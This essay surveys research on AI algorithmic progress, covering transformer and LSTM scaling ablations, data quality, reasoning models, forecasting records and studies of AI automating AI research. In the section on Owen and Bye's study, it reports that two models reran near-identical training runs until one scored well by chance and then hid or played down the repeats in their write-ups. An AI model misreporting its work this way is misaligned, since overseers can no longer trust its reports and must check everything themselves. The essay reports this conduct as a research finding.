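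Most of the extra compute came from spending, which is neither invention nor refinement. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimate that training compute grew 4.1× a year, or more than a million-fold in a decade, and that Moore's law contributed only 32× over the same period. Specialised chip designs helped, but companies also bought many more chips and ran them for longer.

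Later work has mostly raised the estimate of 2.83× a year behind the 22,000× figure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale, found rates that were higher but broadly consistent with earlier ones. Ho has become more doubtful, and notes in a piece for Epoch AI that published estimates run from 1.1× to 300× a year. His best guess is 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2× and 50×, but this includes improvements made after pretraining.

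Ho blames the wide range mostly on a shortage of good data, but he also takes seriously a problem that the economist Parker Whitfill pointed out. Ho's 2024 method assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time. If laboratories with better software tended to use less compute, compute would look less useful than it is, and the method would overestimate software's share of the improvement over time. If they tended to use more compute, the method would underestimate that share. Ho accepts that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than his paper's estimate. That would mean growth of about 1.12× a year and only a threefold gain in total, which is hard to believe given the much larger gaps researchers have since measured in direct experiments.

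The estimated rate of progress also depends on which models are compared. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* compares two models from 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and China's DeepSeek-V3. Training took about 31 million hours of chip time for Llama and 2.8 million hours on weaker chips for DeepSeek. Treating that gap as five months of progress would give a very high yearly rate. But a commenter on *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a forum post that defends such a rate, objects that Meta is widely believed to have used a huge amount of compute to make up for inefficient methods.

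### Taking the transformer apart

None of these estimates shows which improvements were responsible. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out by running *ablations* on a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They undid one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

| Improvement | Gain on its own |
| --- | --- |
| Rescaling the numbers inside the network before each step instead of after it | 1.87× |
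| A newer rule for adjusting parameters (AdamW instead of SGD) | 1.67× |
| A newer way of encoding each token's position in the text | 1.44× |
| A newer activation function, which shapes each artificial neuron's response | 1.17× |
| A different schedule for slowing down the adjustments | Under 1.05× |

Undoing several improvements together had a smaller effect than these figures suggest. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components to the style of 2017, they measured a difference of 1.33×, whereas multiplying the individual gains would give 3.55×. They also compared the modern transformer with an *LSTM* (long short-term memory network), the leading kind of language model before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory, while a transformer lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones. The measured gain from LSTM to modern transformer was 7.9×,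 whereas multiplying the individual gains would give 21.7×.

They explain the shortfall by analogy with cars. A Model T engine might perform far worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the parts around it don't fit. Testing parts this way makes each one look more important than it was. Fifty improvements of 2% multiply to 2.7× only if each keeps its full value when combined with the others, which apparently doesn't happen in language models.

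The size of the shortfall is uncertain, however. The 1.33× comes from scaling laws fitted to many training runs. A direct comparison of individual runs gives 2.7×, much closer to the predicted 3.55×. The ablations also compared models at a loss of 5.3, because the worst of the altered models could not reach a lower one. At that loss, a model typically gives the right token a 1 in 200 chance, so the results are weak evidence about models that people would use.

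Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than 100× of progress at this small scale, even with generous allowances for improvements they did not test. Most of the 22,000× remained unexplained.

### An old breakthrough that keeps paying

They found a possible explanation when they trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million. The exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Because of this small difference, halving the avoidable loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute with a transformer but about 31,000 times as much with an LSTM, so the transformer's advantage grows as the target loss gets lower.

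At one level of loss the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, and at a lower level it needed 29 times less. Extending the curves to the amount of compute typical of notable models in 2017 gives a gain of about 77 times. By contrast, the improvements made to transformers after 2017 gave nearly the same gain at every size tested, with an α of 0.089 when all four components were reverted.

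The transformer is therefore a *scale-dependent innovation*, one whose compute-equivalent gain grows as people use more compute. Gundlach and colleagues identify one other, the correction of a mistaken rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, published the original rule in 2020. It implied that with ten times the compute, developers should make the model about 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9 times as much data. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind showed that the two should grow about equally. Their model Chinchilla was a quarter the size of their earlier Gopher, but beat it after training on more than four times as much text with about the same compute. Kaplan's experiments had used small models, where the wrong rule did little harm.

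Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated everything to 1.3 × 10²² operations, the level their trend gives for 2023. The total gain since the LSTM comes to 3,360×. Logarithms divide it up:

| Source | Gain | Logarithm | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replacing LSTMs with transformers | 352× | ln 352 ≈ 5.86 | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7× | ln 3.7 ≈ 1.31 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× | ln 2.6 ≈ 0.96 | 12% |

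"Everything else" includes a 2× gain, taken from other studies, for *mixture of experts*, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network. The first two rows make up the 88% that the paper attributes to scale-dependent changes, but that figure includes rebalancing, which is a refinement because it changed a training recipe but not the network's working principle. The split is therefore 72% for the breakthrough and 28% for refinement.

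This result means that a smooth curve of progress can come from one idea and growing budgets. If researchers had invented nothing after the transformer in 2017 and had only trained larger ones each year, the models' efficiency relative to an LSTM would still have appeared to grow by about 63% a year, because the transformer's advantage is greater at larger scales. That growth would look like the result of a steady stream of new ideas, but the same models would show no efficiency gain relative to a transformer of the same design.

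Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, reached a similar view in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He argues that developers had always kept their settings close to the best available, with the 2020 rule as the one big exception. He thinks that mistake went uncorrected until 2022 partly because it did little harm until training runs became huge. Byrnes draws much of this from Gundlach and colleagues, so his agreement is not independent evidence.

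Comparing new methods with recent ones avoids much of the illusion. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 2026 and calculates that its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match it, a gain of 3.3×. If it instead tests the new methods at the 2025 budget of 10²⁵, it finds that the old ones would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match them, a gain of 2.5×. Some of the apparent gain came from extra compute, but far less than in a comparison with LSTMs. Davidson guesses that companies measure their progress roughly this way.

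How much credit the transformer deserves also depends partly on how credit is divided. Its gain at 2023 scale needed both the invention and the compute, so, as with the cracking processes in oil refining, no single percentage describes what each would have achieved alone. Small trials can make people underrate a breakthrough. In a small enough test the transformer's gain was only 7.9×, and a method that improves faster with scale could even look worse than the existing one at first.

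### How far to trust the extrapolation

The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, according to Epoch AI, and the 352× figure is for a scale about 100,000 times larger. Nobody has trained an LSTM near that scale to check whether its curve stays straight. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips, far less computing than commercial training uses.

Because α is part of an exponent, small errors in it cause very large errors in the total. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller and 25% larger, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. An earlier version of their paper gave 6,930×, and revisions have since halved that estimate. The transformer and the rebalancing still accounted for most of the gain in every variation, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the total.

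The LSTM baseline may also have been weaker than it needed to be. Researchers spent years working out how to tune large transformers, but the team found very little published work on scaling LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap. They also deliberately left out later variants such as xLSTM. That choice suits a history of what people used, but it leaves open how good LSTMs could have become with further refinement. Oil refiners likewise stopped improving a cracking process once a better one arrived.

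Other omissions probably make the transformer's advantage look smaller than it is. An LSTM has to process a text in order, while a transformer can train on all the tokens in a text at once, so it can use thousands of processors efficiently. Counting operations ignores this difference, as well as software such as FlashAttention, which makes training faster without reducing the number of operations.

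The older estimate of 22,000× is 6.5 times as large as 3,360×. But at 2.83× a year, efficiency would grow 22,000-fold in less than ten years and about 93,000-fold in the eleven years from 2012 to 2023, which would make the gap 28×. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better *tokenisers* (the programs that split text into tokens) or many small innovations might fill the gap. Their rough figures of 3× for data and 1.68× for tokenisers would raise the total to about 17,000×, but only by multiplying separate gains, which their own ablations show to be unreliable.

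### The case for better data

The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks that data drove most of the progress. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) describes 2022 to 2024 as largely a matter of scaling up models and data, with bigger changes to network design becoming common only later. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages. Now they filter heavily, choose the mix of sources carefully, and add *synthetic data*, text that other models write for training. They also spend heavily on data. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2025.

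In *distillation*, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of BERT, a language model from 2018, with 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT itself, so copying a level of performance through distillation takes much less compute than reaching it first. Ho finds Millidge's case persuasive but incomplete, because some researchers tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still measured very fast progress.

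Patel and Han (2026) ran the most direct test in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. For models trained with 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0×, and six years of better recipes gave 3.7×.

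This is consistent with the large role that Gundlach and colleagues give the transformer. The 2019 recipe, GPT-2, was already a transformer, so Patel and Han measured only what came after the breakthrough. The MIT experiments used the same web text for every model, so they could not detect gains from better text. Together, the two studies suggest that one very large invention was followed by years of refinement, much of it in the data.

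Patel and Han say that the two kinds of gain are mostly independent, since adding a fixed effect for each recipe and each data set explains 88% of the variation in scores. But their yearly rates for compute efficiency don't fit this. Recipes and data together improved efficiency by 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12.0× and 3.7× gives 44×. The combined gain was again about a third of the product.

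The result may not hold for the largest models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits a lot from careful filtering, but a large one can learn from a much bigger and messier collection. The benchmarks were also mostly multiple-choice questions in English. Models trained on The Pile, which is rich in scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, scored worse than those trained on the 2019 data, but they might have done better on other tests. Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models mattered less. In their view, its main value was to make very large training runs possible by preventing numerical failures and memory shortages, and a measure of efficiency at small scale does not capture that benefit.

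### Reasoning models and the gains since 2024

All of these experiments concern pretraining, but much of the recent progress came from training done after that stage. Developers make reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which a pretrained model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a general capability scale and o3 scored 149. A measure based on pretraining loss would show almost none of that improvement.

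Ho and a colleague estimated in 2025 that the switch to reasoning models improved capabilities about as much as ten times more pretraining compute would have, although reasoning models cost much more to run. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress accelerated on three of four measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models.

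In November 2026, a pseudonymous blogger pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Many people credit Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents that help with its research, but the blogger suspects it came from the same reasoning breakthrough, a year later. With so few models per company, the data are consistent with either explanation.

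This is good evidence for the landmark account, but the landmark depended on earlier accumulated improvements. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce successful attempts, so a model that never solves a problem learns nothing from trying it. Millidge argues that the method began to work once pretrained models were good enough to succeed some of the time, and he credits their improvement largely to better data.

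Jared Kaplan, whose 2020 rule had needed correcting, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. On 4 December 2026 he wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had each taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026), which was fewer than outsiders had usually guessed.

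If training compute has grown slowly, scale-dependent innovations can't explain much of the recent progress, because their gains come only as compute grows. Ho had already made this point about 2025, when capabilities improved without much growth in training compute, and he thought better data was the more likely cause. So the analysis by Gundlach and colleagues may describe the decade to 2023 well but not the years since.

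Kaplan's statement leaves open whether the progress came from a few large ideas or many small ones, because "algorithmic progress" can cover reinforcement learning, data and routine tuning. He published no breakdown of the kind the MIT team attempted. A low figure for the final training run also excludes the experiments that led up to it. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

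OpenAI's recent record shows that many small improvements can easily be mistaken for one large one. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed loss figures OpenAI published for 13 models, measured on text from its own codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. On a chart, this looks like a breakthrough in February 2026.

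In *gw's Shortform*, forum commenter gw (2026) offers a more mundane explanation. gw recalls that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up its pretraining, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Several larger training runs followed. gw presents this explanation only as a baseline for judging others. If it is right, OpenAI's researchers made their improvements gradually, and the sharp bend in the curve marks when the company first managed to use them together.

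## Forecasting AI: new paradigms or continued scaling

Anyone forecasting AI has to decide whether the methods behind recent progress will keep working. Some researchers expect continued *scaling*, which means training the same basic kind of model with more computation and data. Others think AI needs a new *paradigm*, or basic approach, to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can.

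### Who expects a new paradigm

Before leaving Meta in 2025, Yann LeCun said that AI would not reach human level "just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, describes what he wants to build instead. His design would compress sights and sounds into an abstract summary, discard irrelevant detail and predict how the summary will change, rather than predict the next piece of text. An agent with such a *world model* could simulate the consequences of an action before taking it. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion.

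David Silver led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind, where his AlphaZero program mastered chess without studying human games. His new company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised over $1 billion in April 2026 to build AI that learns from its own experience instead of from human data. Silver wrote that language models were "in good hands" without him, and he doesn't predict that they will fail.

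Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who helped make AlexNet, calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Now that training runs are so large, he thinks the field is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks existing techniques might reach AGI with some innovation, but he puts the chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing at roughly 50%.

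Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, treats ideas like the transformer as rare events that come years apart. The company argues that in between, the field advances mainly by small steps, as researchers enlarge a system, fix what goes wrong and repeat.

Both positions could be right, because Anthropic is describing what researchers do in a typical month and Hassabis is estimating what they still need to finish. Similarly, one large invention and years of routine work contributed to language models after 2017.

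The main disagreement is over whether the current approach will stall before AGI. Anthropic accepts that it could, because more computation and data might not produce the judgement of a great researcher, and progress might then require a replacement for the transformer. The company thinks this is unlikely because every capability it can measure has followed the same curve, which has not yet flattened. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the early part of an S-curve gives little sign of where it will level off.

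Most of these people also have money at stake. LeCun and Silver need investors to believe in alternatives to language models, and Anthropic sells language models. Google DeepMind works on both language models and world models, so Hassabis has less reason to favour either.

### Working out the wait

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) argues that AGI isn't necessarily far away even if it needs a new paradigm. People who think it does need one often conclude that it must be. Alexander lists the landmarks on the way to today's models as neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024, and then asks how long the next one might take.

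He uses *Lindy's law*, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted t years will probably last about t more. His figures match the formula t/(t + s) for the chance of waiting more than s further years. The transformer is nine years old, so by this rule there is a 50% chance of an equally large advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. Deep learning is 16 years old, so there is a 50% chance of an advance as large as that within 16 years and a 25% chance within about five. Many people who expect language models to reach AGI without a new paradigm also expect it to take three to five years.

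The same formula gives a 10% chance of waiting more than 81 years for the next transformer. Such a wide range is reasonable when the estimate rests on a single event. The formula follows from assuming that advances arrive at random, at a constant but unknown rate, and estimating that rate from one advance in nine years. With n advances in T years, the chance of waiting more than s years is (T/(T + s))ⁿ. The table applies the general formula to Alexander's landmarks, taking 1955 as the date of the first.

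| Size of advance | Advances counted | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 10% chance of more than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 1 since 2017 | 3 years | 9 years | 81 years |
| Transformer or larger | 2 since 2010 | 2.5 years | 7 years | 35 years |
| Transformer or larger | 4 since 1955 | 5 years | 13 years | 55 years |
| Deep learning | 1 since 2010 | 5 years | 16 years | 144 years |
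| Deep learning or larger | 3 since 1955 | 7 years | 18 years | 82 years |

His early dates hold up fairly well. Counting from 1955 lengthens the wait, but that period includes decades when the field had few researchers and slow computers. Alexander expects the growing number of researchers to offset, and perhaps more than offset, the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

A bigger problem is that the next large advance may not be the one AGI needs. If each transformer-sized advance has only a 50% chance of being the right one, the time until there is a 25% chance of having it rises from three years to six, and the median from nine to 18. If AGI instead needs two such advances, which Hassabis considers possible, the chance of having both within s years is (s/(9 + s))². That chance reaches 25% after nine years and 50% after almost 22. Someone who thinks AGI needs several new ideas can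 therefore reasonably expect a long delay, even using Alexander's method.

Researchers must also develop a new idea after finding it. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but Alexander thinks that most of that time went into scaling up and that companies now have enough computing power to scale a new idea quickly. This is plausible for a method that can learn from existing text. World models need other data, ideally first-person video of everyday tasks, and the publication Transformer reports that start-ups are paying people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry. The head of one world-model company compares today's world models to GPT-2, which came out more than three years before ChatGPT.

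Alexander also expects a new paradigm to take over wherever language models stop improving, with progress continuing at about the same rate. If so, a forecaster can extend the current trend without knowing which technology will sustain it. Progress continued this way in chip making, where line widths kept shrinking as one light source replaced another, but not in image recognition, where AlexNet broke sharply with the trend in hand-designed methods.

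### A jump with little warning

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) expects a much sharper break. He describes an old scenario in which a small team's AI goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within days, weeks or months, using very little computing power. Most AI safety researchers now dismiss this scenario, but Byrnes thinks it is closer to the truth than what they expect.

Byrnes thinks the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, is more or less one uniform learning algorithm, simple enough for a fairly small genome to specify. With that one design, people invented farming, science and computers. He concludes that a powerful general learning algorithm exists and that AI researchers have not found it. He guesses that human-level AI could run on about one consumer gaming chip and could be trained from scratch on one. The world already has vastly more computing power than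 that, so years of visible scaling would not follow the discovery.

In a comment on the post, a reader estimates that a brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, which would cost roughly $200,000. Spread over 30 years, that is about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, close to what a top gaming chip can do at low precision. By this rough check, the guess is less outlandish than it sounds. But at that speed one chip would take 30 years to learn what an adult knows, so a developer who wanted results quickly would need hundreds.

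Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that could make someone very rich. His exceptions include Bitcoin, wheels on suitcases and arguably the nuclear chain reaction. Wheeled suitcases show that people can overlook a simple idea for decades, but far more people are now trying to improve AI than ever tried to improve luggage.

The first version of a new technology is also usually poor. Early transistors were unreliable, and the transformer's advantage was modest in small tests. If a new AI paradigm started the same way, people who saw the early version would have some warning, but the public might not. When an American committee dismissed the jet engine in 1940, a German jet had already flown in secret.

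Other readers disagreed about why several alternatives to the transformer, including xLSTM and Mamba, roughly match it without clearly beating it. One reader took this as a sign that all these designs share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. Another replied that the bottleneck might come from the general approach they share, in which case a different approach could avoid it. Both explanations fit the evidence so far.

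For a forecaster, the main difference between Alexander and Byrnes is that Alexander expects today's trend to remain a good guide after a new paradigm arrives, while Byrnes expects it to be useful only until then.

### How forecasts have done

Recent forecasts give some idea of how well trends have predicted AI progress. Benjamin Todd (2026), founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that the public and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records at predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

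| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
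| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems | Median AI researcher in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most, but he had given only a 7% chance of AI solving such a famous mathematics problem by the end of 2027.

At least one forecast overestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025, described AI taking over its own development within about two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September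 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

Forecasters were also right to expect little effect on economic output and employment so far. High test scores do not always make a model useful at work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the group's standard for an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale.

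### What the forecasters missed

Most of the forecasters who predicted too little progress underestimated how far developers would take an existing invention. Reasoning models had appeared in September 2024, before nearly all these forecasts. Todd recalls that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and that he often put his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, so he had underestimated the refinement of a breakthrough that had already happened.

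Todd also had not fully appreciated that a model whose test score rises from 2% to 4% has doubled its success rate. Another doubling from 10% would take it to 20%, but someone who counts percentage points would expect only 12%. Counting this way also makes a series of small improvements look less important than it is.

Mathematics is a partial exception. Todd had expected a larger gap between AI performance on hard problems with known answers and on problems that need a new insight. Todd underestimated what the existing approach could do, since the models that closed the gap were still language models.

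The changing mix of companies explains some of the errors in revenue forecasts. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, and total growth sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of the total. If one company earns $10 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. A forecast that extended the combined trend would be too low, even though neither company's growth had sped up.

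Revenue pays for chips and researchers, so forecasters who misjudge revenue can misjudge capability as a result. Todd's scoring cannot separate the two errors because it compares only forecast and actual results, leaving out the spending, computation and methods behind them. A panel could separate them by asking its members to forecast those inputs too. His sample also consists mostly of mathematics, programming and revenue over 18 unusually fast months, so it shows that forecasters underestimated the pace of progress in this period, but not that they always do.

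### Was Mythos Preview a jump?

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a useful test of how smoothly AI improves. It came two months after Claude Opus 4.6 and was far better at hacking. Anthropic's own version of the Capabilities Index showed about six months of progress in those two months, while outside estimates on Epoch AI's version put the model close to the existing trend.

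Todd suspected that the two indexes disagreed because Anthropic's contained more programming and agent tasks. A reader said that both results came from the same Anthropic data, which an outsider had converted to Epoch AI's scale. If so, the results differ because people compared the model with different things. Mythos Preview was a jump for Anthropic, which had been behind on the index, but not much of one for the industry.

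Todd considered several explanations for the jump, including chance and an unusually large training run. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a much larger model. A company that spends more to get a better model early cannot do so again every two months. Todd also considered whether AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research. The company's researchers said the model made them about four times as productive, but he thought a factor of 1.6 was more realistic. Overall progress had to be three times as fast to explain the jump, but he estimated that this gain would make it only about 1.2 times as fast, because research also depends on computing power.

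Mythos Preview deviated from the trend much less than AlexNet did, even on the measure that made it look most sudden. It made six months of progress in two, which put it four months ahead of schedule. AlexNet was more than four years ahead, since it beat the trend by nine points when error rates had been falling by about two points a year.

A small deviation can still have large effects. According to Anthropic, the model found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in its first weeks of restricted use, so many that the bottleneck shifted from finding them to fixing them. A forecaster could have predicted the model's index score accurately without foreseeing this.

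### If most progress is routine

Anthropic uses its claim about incremental progress to argue that AI can speed up AI research without having brilliant ideas. If most of the work is scaling something up and fixing what breaks, automating it should make progress much faster, even if people still choose the direction.

How much AI speeds up a project depends on the parts it cannot speed up, a limit known in computing as *Amdahl's law*. Suppose a project takes 100 days: 10 for choosing what to do, 50 for routine labour and 40 for running experiments on a fixed number of chips. If AI does the routine labour ten times faster, the project still takes 55 days, so it is only 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic has run into this limit, as its engineers produce code so quickly that reviewing it has become a bottleneck.

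Even a large speed-up might not last, because automated refinement would reach the limits of today's approach sooner, and further progress would then depend on another invention. Anthropic's argument therefore holds only if the current paradigm has plenty of room to improve or AI can eventually find the next one.

The company's evidence is strongest for work with a clear goal. It asks each new model to speed up the code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 sped it up by a factor of about 3 in May 2025, and Mythos Preview by a factor of about 52 in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a factor of 4. In a more open-ended experiment, teams of Claude agents looked for ways to get a weak model to supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two researchers closed 23% in a week. But people had chosen the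 problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

The evidence on judgement is weaker. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, that copy preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

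### Two tests of AI as a researcher

Two studies from October 2026 seem to disagree about how close AI is to doing this work. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well models design experiments and interpret the results. They gave each model eight research problems, such as choosing the best training text from a large unfiltered collection. The model described each experiment, and a separate AI wrote and ran the code, so the model's programming skill mattered little. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. At least two human experts worked on each problem under the same limits, and the models were compared with the best expert.

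The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% range 1.15 to 4.37), meaning that it needed less than half the computation to reach the same result. In the 100-day project, that would cut 40 days of experiments to about 17 and the whole project from 55 days to 32. Efficiency had doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months since. The quality of the final results kept doubling about every 15 months, so the models were mainly getting to good answers sooner.

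Jaffe and Sherburn also checked whether the models had invented anything. An AI searched the literature and sorted 540 of the models' final submissions into four classes.

| Class | What it means |
| --- | --- |
| Tuned | Follows an existing recipe |
| Composed | Combines published parts in a new way |
| Modified | Changes the structure of at least one part |
| Invented | Contains a structural part not found in the literature |

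None of the 540 AI submissions counted as invented, but neither did any of the human experts' submissions, so this is weak evidence that AI can refine but not invent. Of the experts' submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent a method, or these problems may not need a new one. The bar for invention is also high enough that the transformer might be a borderline case, since its main component, attention, was already three years old.

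In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) at Epoch AI gave two models the harder task of developing a new post-training method. They compared the results with self-distillation policy optimization, a recent human-developed method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method. Each had 3,000 chip-hours, 75 times the TasteVal budget.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Even that small gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance. They hid or played down the repeats in their write-ups, so a person would have had to check everything.

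The models had difficulty carrying out a known idea as well as coming up with new ones. Newer models with prior knowledge of the human method still failed to match it. One of them, Fable 5.1, tried to implement the method and gave up after several bad results. This is a problem for Anthropic's argument, which treats carrying out a known idea as the routine part of research.

The human method is also an unusually demanding standard. Researchers published it because it worked, and nobody counted the teams that tried something else and failed. Most human teams with 3,000 chip-hours and no knowledge of the answer might have failed too. Owen and Bye tested only one method and plan to repeat the exercise with others.

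Other studies find similar limits. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had experienced researchers score AI safety proposals, then used the scores to pair a preferred proposal with a less preferred one. Claude Fable 5 chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, whereas human researchers would agree about 77% of the time and guessing would give 50%. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with what human researchers went on to publish. The models could identify the directions a field was taking but were worse at turning them into concrete approaches. Both studies score models on agreement with people, so a model with a good idea that nobody shared would score badly. Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents did all the engineering for unpublished projects, but the original researchers rejected the results.

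In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, AI and people have contributed different kinds of improvement. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, distinguish shallow improvements from deeper ones. AI helped with four recent improvements, while deeper ones came from people, including Muon, a new rule for adjusting a network's parameters that cut training time by 21%.

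When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling rate into a published model of AI progress, the estimated chance that better research judgement alone would make progress self-reinforcing rose from 51% to 88%. The median date for AI far beyond human ability moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the skills they did not measure, such as choosing which problems to work on, will improve just as fast.

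### Observations that would separate the views

Learning from experience is the ability that LeCun and Silver most expect language models to lack. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports on a test in which models repeatedly play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers. So far they show little sign of learning from their mistakes. If their scores stay flat for several generations of models while other test results keep rising, the case that AI needs a new idea will be much stronger. Rising scores would instead mean that scaling had produced an ability its critics thought it could not.

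Researchers can also test a proposed replacement for the transformer at several sizes and measure how quickly its advantage grows with computation. The growth rate matters because a new method may look unimpressive in small trials, as the transformer did. A design that improved faster than the transformer as computation increased would be a serious challenger even if it started out behind. If it only matched the transformer at every size, that would support the view that most gains come from scale.

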